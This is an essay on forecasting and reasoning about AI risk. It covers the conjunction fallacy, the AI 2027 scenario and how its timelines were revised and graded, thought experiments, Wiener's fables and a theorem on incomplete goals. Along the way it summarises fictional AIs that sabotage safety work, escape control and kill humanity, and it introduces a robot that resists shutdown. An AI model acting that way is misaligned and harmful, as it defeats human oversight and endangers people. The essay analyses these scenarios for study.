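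Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Even then, 57 per cent of 75 students rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When they asked 60 students which option they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, which was the worse bet. Training in statistics helped more, as 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake.

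Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a statement fits what they know about Linda, and feminism fits. When they left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Stories about the future mostly persuade by supplying causes. In another experiment, 115 students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the share who made this error fell to 29 per cent. Each fact was as likely as before, so the link between age and heart attacks must have caused much of the error. Motives have a similar effect. Some students read about a shady businessman and judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee. Others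 judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and they gave higher estimates.

Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high guesses, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters also gave a higher chance to a sharp rise in oil prices followed by a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption than to the fall by itself.

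No single forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The second group might reasonably have given a higher estimate because the question reminded them of Poland, but in that case the first group had overlooked an important route to the outcome and its estimate was too low. Either way, mentioning Poland raised the average estimate without giving forecasters any new information about it.

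Asking for counts instead of percentages made the error much less common. In a written version of the heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students broke the rule. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many of the 100 were over 55 and had had one, only 25 per cent broke it. They didn't try this on long scenarios, but a reader can, by asking how many of 1,000 futures that might follow from today contain a Russian invasion of Poland, and how many of those also contain a diplomatic break.

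### Ten likely steps

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, meant to aid forecasting. Its probability is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given all those before it. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given those before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, the probability is about 35 per cent. With twenty steps at 80 per cent, it is just over 1 per cent.

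A reader who meets the steps one at a time and finds each of them reasonable can easily mistake this for finding the whole story reasonable. Readers absorbed in a story also notice fewer false notes. Tversky and Kahneman added that scenarios make an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten stages, each 95 per cent reliable, fails 40 per cent of the time. Its success is easy to imagine as a single story, but its failure could begin at any of the ten stages and is unlikely at each.

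### The multiple-stage fallacy

The same arithmetic can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he then had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

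In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate an error he had earlier called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes three mistakes. People multiply the probabilities they currently assign to each stage, when they should imagine that the earlier stages have already happened and ask how likely the next one would then be. They forget that the outcome could happen without one of the stages. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages drives the product towards zero, which gives sceptics a reason to add them.

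An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose that a forecaster in 2015 sees a one-in-five chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass any given stage 90 per cent of the time, and a four-in-five chance that he is a weak one, who would pass 40 per cent of the time. At the outset, his chance of passing any single stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 per cent, the figure Silver used. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11 per cent, seven times Silver's figure, because the stages are correlated: they all depend on whether he is a strong candidate. After four successes the forecaster should be 87 per cent sure that Trump is strong, and should give him a 72 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, close to the market odds.

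Silver may still have been right to think the nomination unlikely in 2015. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and someone who conditions properly and counts only the necessary steps will get a correct answer from correct inputs. But people find it hard to imagine how surprised they would be if the earlier steps happened.

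*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite trick, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the chance of each. If ten independent routes each have a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them occurs is 18 per cent. Someone who makes the reasonable-sounding guess of 10 per cent for each will get 65 per cent.

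So readers may believe a detailed scenario too much if they take it in as a story, and too little if they break it into twenty pieces and multiply their probabilities. People have read the best-known AI scenario in both ways.

### How *AI 2027* was made

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly, and Eli Lifland had an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. They worked with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Press coverage at the launch in April 2025 was inconsistent about whether the result was a forecast or fiction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it "a detailed fictional scenario" in the text.

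In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them in early 2027. Over that year, OpenBrain's systems automate coding, then all AI research, and become far better than people at every intellectual task, while their goals drift away from those of their makers. Researchers notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety work, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

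The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AIs design successors that share their goals, take over the economy through robot factories, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and gets its AI under control with only a few months to spare.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to show how things might go well.

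Lifland gave further reasons for the second ending in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The authors thought the race ending was more likely, but worried that publishing only one ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make it seem realistic because of the rivalry between governments. Lifland agreed that in the good ending they published, humanity gets luckier than it should in several places.

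### Why they told one concrete story

*AI 2027* acknowledges the objection from the conjunction rule. It calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. Its defence is that writing out the whole picture revealed overlooked questions and connections, much as the American military learns from war games about Taiwan. It also complains that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and aims to let people see years later who was right.

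Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent is less likely to come true than one of between 3 and 12 per cent, but may be more useful. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, and filled in the rest knowing that those details were improbable. For example, they had to give the AIs specific goals, and he recalled that they gave the ones they chose perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

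An author who always chooses the likeliest event will write an unusually quiet future. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. Such an author would leave it out every month, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. Lifland thought in hindsight that the scenario should have included more strange events, though critics would have seized on each of them.

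Lifland also said that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. This is a good reason to write one for people who have ignored the subject. But the same feeling of reality misled the forecasters in Istanbul, and a reader who feels it hasn't learned anything about how likely the events are.

The title also caused confusion. When the authors published, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches or beats the best people at everything, but they did not think it more likely than not that such AI would arrive by then. For example, a forecaster might give 15 per cent to 2027, 14 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, and spread the rest over later decades. 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would be an 85 per cent chance that it was wrong. In November 2025 the authors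 added a note to the site explaining the distinction.

### The models behind the dates

The scenario comes with several research supplements, but its dates mostly did not come from them. According to Lifland, the forecast of computing power did feed into the story, but the forecasts of when and how fast AI would take off came late. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, because later events depended on the earlier dates, so these forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

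The timeline model relied heavily on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals. The forecasters extended this trend to the level they thought would amount to a superhuman programmer, then estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

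Both parts involve large guesses, and the most important is the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. The authors gave this a weight of 45 per cent, and gave another 45 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

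6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after five years, or after ten if each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time than the last. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum of the doubling times, so a system that can only manage one-second tasks today reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage a week's work.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the model in a long post, arguing that its superexponential curve came with little justification, produced early dates almost regardless of what AI could do at present, and fitted the past data badly. titotal objected to people treating a rough model as rigorous research and attaching it to a gripping short story, not to rough models in general.

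Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were good and that the team had changed the model because of them, as it had after earlier criticism from Peter Johnson. He rejected the view that such work has little value, and he still defended the curve. He argued that an AI will at some point be better than the best people at tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. He added that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task should need fewer new skills than going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one. In the later model he gave superexponential growth a weight of 90 per cent.

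The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the curve bends upwards eventually. Lifland called the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the two biggest limitations of the method. His 2025 forecast allowed for mistakes like this. The model's middle estimate for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was December 2028, but he put his at 2030 in case the model was wrong in ways he hadn't thought of.

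By August 2026 the team wanted a better method, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second works roughly as follows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that at a 20-fold speed-up a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would get there in the spring of 2028.

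All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took some confidence from this. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had supplied the inputs. The authors chose the inputs by judgement, and admitted they might have unconsciously leaned towards the answer they already believed.

### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's middle estimates, which are for three different milestones, have moved later and then earlier again. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

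| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The move to mid 2028 comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo leads. The last change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the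 scenario on this measure. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

Supporters can say this forecast responds to evidence, which seems fairer than critics' description of it as wandering, because the team published its reasons for each change. But the return to 2027 doesn't show that the original reasoning was sound, since the team had replaced much of it by then.

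### Scoring the scenario

*AI 2027* is specific enough to check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most other predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measure.

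The August review also listed misses. In the scenario, China's leadership recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026, merges the country's AI research and gathers its chips at one huge site, but the reviewers saw no sign of this. The leading companies were also less secure than the scenario had predicted OpenBrain would be by then. But the scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and the reviewers found a gap of about seven.

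*AI 2027 tracker*, an outside count, assessed 53 predictions in spring 2026. It rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were emerging, and nine could not yet be tested. So 27 predictions were at least on track, which is 51 per cent of the total or 61 per cent of those that could be tested.

A score like this is hard to interpret without a competing forecast for comparison. Predicting that AI agents would improve at programming was not very daring in April 2025, and a simple extrapolation of existing trends might have scored as well on many items. However, in an earlier scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw American controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, although he got many other things wrong.

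Kokotajlo uses the score sensibly. He writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, he measures their pace against the scenario's and adjusts the remaining dates to match. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it places 12 months after publication should arrive after 16. The scenario doesn't need to be probable to be useful for this comparison.

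But it measures only the part of the story that has happened. *AI 2027* warned that its forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than what followed, because it relied mostly on straight-line extrapolation. Nearly everything that made the scenario famous comes later, including the takeover and the deaths. The arrival of programming tools on schedule is evidence about the pace of progress, but hardly any evidence about whether superhuman machines would kill people. Lifland himself gave less than a 50 per cent chance that misaligned AIs in control of the world would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take so few of their resources.

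### Readers in government and elsewhere

The scenario reached far more people than its authors expected. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended it while noting that nobody can predict the future. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the team had offered prizes for them. Readers who have only one detailed future to think about are likely to give it too much weight, even if its authors often call it one of many.

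Vice-President Vance is the best-known official to have read *AI 2027*. He discussed it in May 2025 with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same dilemma when it votes. The similarity doesn't show that Vance got the idea from the scenario, since many people in Washington were already arguing about AI in those terms.

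### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spend most of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) arguing that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the middle, they tell a story about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. The survivors depend on AI for treatment, and by the end of the story everyone is dead.

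Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to take their story as a prediction of how events will go. They say it is hard to predict how an AI would win but easy to predict that it would, just as it is easy to predict that Deep Blue would beat a beginner. They expect their version of how it wins to be wrong, not least because a real superintelligence would think of better methods than they can.

If the story works that way, the low combined probability of Sable's adventures is no objection to the book, which claims that a great many routes lead to the same end. Sable takes only one of them. But then the conclusion has to rest on the remainder of the book, including the claim that a superhuman AI would want something incompatible with human survival. Listing many routes also invites error, because readers may slightly overestimate the chance of each one and then add them up. And because the book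 doesn't commit to any dates for Sable's story, nobody can score it as people have scored *AI 2027*.

### What one scenario can establish

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. The conjunction rule gives a lower bound. If a reader gives a whole scenario a 1 per cent chance, its outcome must have at least a 1 per cent chance, and more if it could happen in other ways. For a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*, this lower bound is too close to zero to be useful.

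A reader can raise the probability by removing details the outcome doesn't depend on. The "race" ending would not change much if nobody leaked a memo, or if China developed its own system instead of stealing one. It does require AI research to be automated and then accelerate, the resulting systems to have goals their makers did not intend, and people to hand them control or fail to keep it. People can argue about these claims without the story.

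Feasibility is a low standard, but it matters when someone says that a thing could not happen. A scenario is feasible if each step could really follow from the one before, and experts on the particular steps are best placed to judge that. The unsuccessful attempts at a safer ending show which political assumption kept failing, though they don't prove that no such ending exists.

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. It describes what the team thinks governments should do, which in the story delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A plan can be good even if people probably won't follow it, but the arithmetic of long chains still applies to whether it would work if they did. If ten parts must all succeed and each is 80 per cent reliable, the plan fails about nine times out of ten unless it has a fallback.

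A scenario can also help people find out where they disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast on which Kokotajlo discussed his expectations with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They agreed on more than their host had expected. They differed mainly on one step, whether AI systems that improve AI research would set off a feedback loop strong enough to produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability at more than 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20, and neither needed to mention OpenBrain to explain why.

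## When a story amounts to an argument

Kokotajlo and Erdil no longer needed the story about OpenBrain once they had found the claim they disagreed on. Philosophers of science dispute whether the story in a thought experiment can always be dropped from the reasoning this way. A thought experiment is an imagined case that people use to test or support a general claim, and physicists seem to have learned a good deal from such cases without using any equipment. If a story about falling stones can teach people something about real stones, a story about machines might teach them something about real machines.

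### Galileo's falling stones

Both sides usually argue over the same example. Followers of Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo imagined tying a small stone to a large one and letting them fall together. Three premises lead to a contradiction:

1. A body's natural speed of fall is proportional to its weight.
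2. When two bodies are joined, their weights add up.
3. When a faster body and a slower one are joined, the pair falls at a speed between theirs.

Suppose the stones weigh 8 and 4 units and fall at speeds of 8 and 4. By the first two premises, the pair weighs 12 and falls at 12. By the third, it falls at a speed between 4 and 8. At least one premise must be false, and Galileo rejected the first.

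Galileo's thought experiment does not prove that all bodies fall equally fast in a vacuum, although many accounts say it does. El Skaf (2018) shows in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* that it does not prove this because the two stones are made of the same material. Suppose that speed depends on density instead of weight. Gold is about 19 times as dense as water and silver about 10 times, so equal volumes joined together are about 15 times as dense as water. The pair would then fall at an intermediate speed, as the third premise requires, without contradiction. Galileo held a theory of this kind around 1590, when he first wrote down the thought experiment. He needed further arguments to give it up, and they relied partly on observation. For example, he reported that in a fall of 100 cubits a ball of gold would not beat one of copper by four fingers' breadth.

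### Whether the story can be removed

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004) that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. He says that pure thought cannot produce knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know, and that the only dependable way he knows to do this is by argument. In his thought experiment about falling bodies, Galileo could have used a cannonball and a musket ball, or a brick and a pebble, and reached the same conclusion. A reader given only the premises would find the case less vivid but would have just as much reason to believe the result.

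Norton's account deals well with thought experiments that contradict each other. One of his examples is a helicopter rotor, whose lift equals the mass of air it pushes down each second multiplied by the speed of that air. Doubling the rotor's radius gives it four times the area, and if it also turns half as fast, it moves twice the mass of air at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. Repeating this forever seems to give an infinite rotor that stands still and lifts a helicopter. But someone could equally start with a motionless rotor and double its size forever, ending with an infinite, motionless rotor that has no lift.

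Both stories are easy to picture, so picturing them can't settle which is right. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown argues against Norton that the best thought experiments let the mind grasp laws of nature directly. He would need to explain how anyone could tell a real grasp from a mistaken one. Norton looks for a false premise, and finds it in the assumption that endless doubling leads to a possible machine. That assumption is false because a motionless rotor moves no air and so produces no lift.

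In *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (Gendler, 1998), Tamar Gendler objects that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. Galileo's contradiction shows that one of the premises is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. An Aristotelian could keep the first premise by saying that two stones on a string are still two bodies, while two stones melted together are one. But someone who pictures the string getting shorter and tighter will find it hard to believe that the stones suddenly speed up when they become a single body. Gendler considers that reaction a good reason to give up the Aristotelian's premise.

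Norton can reply by adding a fourth premise, that how firmly two stones are joined makes no difference to their fall. He also asks why anyone should trust the reaction if it is something other than an argument from experience. The reaction is not quite right in this case. El Skaf reports a calculation by David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg for lead balls that have fallen through air long enough to stop accelerating. Two unequal balls tied side by side fall at a speed between their separate speeds. Melted into one ball, they fall faster than either, because one large ball has less surface for its weight. So in air, how the bodies are joined does matter, though the cause is air resistance. Strohminger, in *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment*, also objects that the standard reading is implausible because it counts almost anything as a body.

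Nersessian (1991), in *Why Do Thought Experiments Work?*, focuses more on what happens in a reader's head. She proposes that readers build a mental model of the situation and run it, guided by the narrative form. Galileo also has readers imagine the small stone resting on the large one. The small stone presses down while both are at rest, but readers can see that it stops pressing when they imagine both falling. Nersessian says that someone could turn this into a premise only after performing the thought experiment.

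This seems a better description of how people read Galileo than Norton's claim that they are carrying out an argument without noticing, but it doesn't explain why they should believe what they see. Norton imagines a motor that drives a generator, which powers the motor, while a meter shows electricity to spare. The model runs well in the mind but violates the conservation of energy. Nersessian herself notes that thought experiments always work by the time they are published, and that readers rarely see the failures. Readers who are impressed by how well thought experiments work are therefore judging from a very favourable sample.

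A weakness of Norton's own position is that it's hard to see what could refute it. He says a single thought experiment that nobody can rewrite as an argument would be enough. But a defender can always add a missing step as a premise, and Norton counts as logic any system that picks out good inferences by their form. Camilleri (2014), in *Toward a constructivist epistemology of thought experiments in science*, takes a position in between. He denies that performing a thought experiment is just inference, but thinks that a logical argument takes shape as someone works through it.

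For stories about machines, the difference between stones and machines matters more than these philosophers' disagreement. People have watched things fall all their lives, so their mental model of two falling stones draws on real experience, even if they have never put it into words. A reader who imagines a superintelligent machine has no such experience and has to build the model from something else, probably from people and films. Writing out the premises is therefore more important for these stories than it was for Galileo's.

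### Dennett's advice

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for stories that work mainly by producing a strong reaction. He was replying to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Readers are supposed to agree that the man understands nothing, and to conclude that a computer following rules doesn't understand anything either. Dennett thought they agreed because they pictured something far too simple, like a man shuffling a few slips of paper. A rule book that could sustain a conversation would be enormous, and it is less obvious whether the man and the book together would understand Chinese.

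Dennett used many intuition pumps himself and did not mean the term as an insult. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he treated Galileo's case as a rigorous argument, unlike the looser stories that the term describes. For those, he recommended "turning the knobs", a method he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, which means changing the details one at a time to see whether the verdict stays the same. If changing a supposedly incidental detail changes the verdict, the verdict depended partly on that detail.

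The same test is useful for Galileo's stones. Painting them yellow or doubling both weights doesn't affect the conclusion. Making one of gold and the other of wood does, because the stones then differ in density as well as weight. El Skaf uses this against Norton, who describes the particulars of a thought experiment as irrelevant to its conclusion. Norton could answer that the relevant particulars belong among the premises. Either way, varying the details is a practical way to find premises that the storyteller never stated.

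### Wiener's fables

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the idea that machines must stay under human control because people built them. His main evidence was a real draughts program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics he had not foreseen.

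Wiener then turned to stories about magic. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, can't stop it, and is close to drowning when his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Someone from the factory where his son works tells him that machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man then wishes for his son to come back. When a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his third wish to send it away.

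Wiener thought such tales assumed that magic was "literal-minded", and he expected the same trouble wherever people hand a task to something very unlike themselves. If they use a machine they can't interrupt in time, he warned, its goal had better be what they actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave two examples without magic. An owner who sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible may be bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. And if the rules of a war game don't match what a country wants, a machine that learns nuclear strategy from the game may win on points even though the country doesn't survive.

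In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the tales and warned again that magic gives people what they ask for instead of what they should have asked for.

### "The Monkey's Paw" as premises

With the talisman removed, Wiener's warning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person gives a powerful agent a stated goal.
2. The statement leaves out something the person cares about.
3. The agent pursues the stated goal and gives no weight to anything else.
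4. The agent's way of reaching the goal damages what the person left out.
5. The person can't stop the agent in time or undo the damage.
6. The damage is worse than the goal was worth.
7. So the person ends up worse off than if he had asked for nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only sets up the case. "The Monkey's Paw" supports the second premise well. Nobody who wishes for £200 thinks to add that his son should stay alive, and readers can confirm from their own requests that they never list everything they care about. The sixth premise is also hard to doubt in this case, since almost any parent would give up £200 to save a child.

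Jacobs stipulates the third premise by making the paw magical. Wiener had an independent reason to accept it for machines, because a draughts program chooses moves only by their score. The case is less clear for a language model. A model asked to raise £200 would know that people would not accept a son's death to get it, since it has learned from huge amounts of human writing, probably including Jacobs's story. But knowing what people want doesn't guarantee that it will act on that knowledge, because its training may have rewarded something simpler.

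Jacobs introduces the fourth premise without arguing for it. A man could receive £200 in countless ways, and hardly any of them involve a death. The paw finds a fatal one because, according to the sergeant-major who brings it from India, a holy man put a spell on it to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it will be sorry. The paw understands what the father loves well enough to take it from him, so it is not literal-minded. Wiener's 1960 summary omits the holy man, and a reader who has only the summary may blame the death on the wording of the wish.

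Removing the malice from a story can change whether it works as an argument. If the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw" were merely literal and granted the wish in the easiest way, the father would probably find some money in a drawer. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" works better without malice, because the broom needs no ill will. It carries water, as the boy asked, and causes harm only by continuing too long. The bottle factory story has the same structure without the magic.

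The apprentice's story supports the fifth premise too, as does Wiener's point about speed. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. An operator may have a working off switch but not learn in time that he should use it.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

A theorem from 2020 fills the gap in the fourth premise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a machine that optimises an incomplete goal. They assumed the following:

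- People value L features of the world, and more of any feature is always better for them.
- All the features draw on limited resources, so once nothing is left over, more of one means less of another.
- Each feature has a minimum, below which it can't fall.
- The machine's goal mentions only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and more of any of these always raises its score.
- The machine keeps raising its score as far as the resources allow.

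They proved that if the machine settles into a final state, every feature the goal leaves out is at its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that counts towards its score. The score would go up, so the state would not be final.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Wiener's factory has 100 units of resources to divide between bottles and safety, and at least 1 unit must go to safety. The owner judges the result by multiplying the units spent on bottles by the units spent on safety, but tells the machine only to maximise bottles.

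| Stage | Bottles | Safety | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 40 units unused | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Machine has used the spare units | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Machine has taken half the units from safety | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| End | 99 | 1 | 99 |

At first the machine triples the value its owner gets, and he may well conclude that it is working as intended. But it eventually leaves him far worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out the exact conditions under which such losses have no limit, whichever incomplete goal is chosen.

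In the theorem, scarcity replaces the malice in Jacobs's story, because even a machine that is completely indifferent to safety has a use for the resources that safety takes up. The theorem also covers every goal that leaves something out, which no collection of stories could establish. A programmer who adds one forgotten feature to the list is therefore no safer unless the list is then complete.

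Because the assumptions are explicit, a critic can attack them one at a time. The first is that more of a feature in the goal always raises the score, so there is no point at which the machine has enough. If the owner had asked for 60 units of bottles and no more, the machine could have stopped at the second row of the table. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to "The Monkey's Paw", where the father asked for a fixed sum, but it applies much better to the broom. The second assumption is that the features compete for resources. If unsafe machinery breaks down and reduces the factory's output of bottles, then making the most bottles requires some safety, even though the goal doesn't mention it. The third is that the machine optimises strongly, since one that optimises only weakly may never get past the second row.

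Whether real AI systems meet these conditions depends on how companies build and train them, so neither a proof nor a story can settle it. But the theorem does help people decide what to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people do better if the machine leaves the unmentioned features unchanged, or if people can revise its goal as it runs. The second remedy fits Wiener's emphasis on speed, since the factory owner would do very well if he checked the figures after the first stage and changed the instructions.

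"The Monkey's Paw" is still better at showing how easily an omission goes unnoticed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a list of everything people value and a shorter list given to the machine, so they can say what happens to the missing items. A real factory owner has only the shorter list and doesn't know what is missing from it. Jacobs puts the reader in the same position. The father wishes for £200 to finish paying for his house, a modest sum that his son suggests. Most readers notice nothing wrong with the wish until the man from the factory arrives. The father then tries to correct the omission with a second wish, asking to have his son alive again, but he doesn't mention the injuries.

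## One idea as a story and as a theorem: the robot that resists being switched off

Wiener's factory owner only had to notice in time that he should stop the machine. In a scene Marvin Minsky wrote for the novel *The Turing Option* (1992), a robot's maker does notice and reaches for the switch, but the robot pushes him away. In 2016, four researchers at Berkeley modeled much the same situation as a game with three moves and worked out when a robot would leave its switch alone.

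### How Minsky came to write a novel

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky explained intelligence as the joint work of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. His friend Harry Harrison, a veteran science fiction writer, liked the ideas and suggested that a novel could bring them to more readers. Minsky (1992) recalled answering that he didn't have the right talents. Harrison then offered to draft the plot if Minsky would supply the technical material.

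Their hero, Brian Delaney, is a young prodigy working on AI when corporate raiders shoot him in the head. A surgeon reconnects what is left of his brain with implanted chips, and Brian has to work out his own research again. The surgery gave Minsky a way to explain his theory of the mind within the story. The critic in the Los Angeles Times review *‘The Turing Option’* thought the novel hardly worth discussing as literature, but worth thinking about because Minsky understood what was technically possible.

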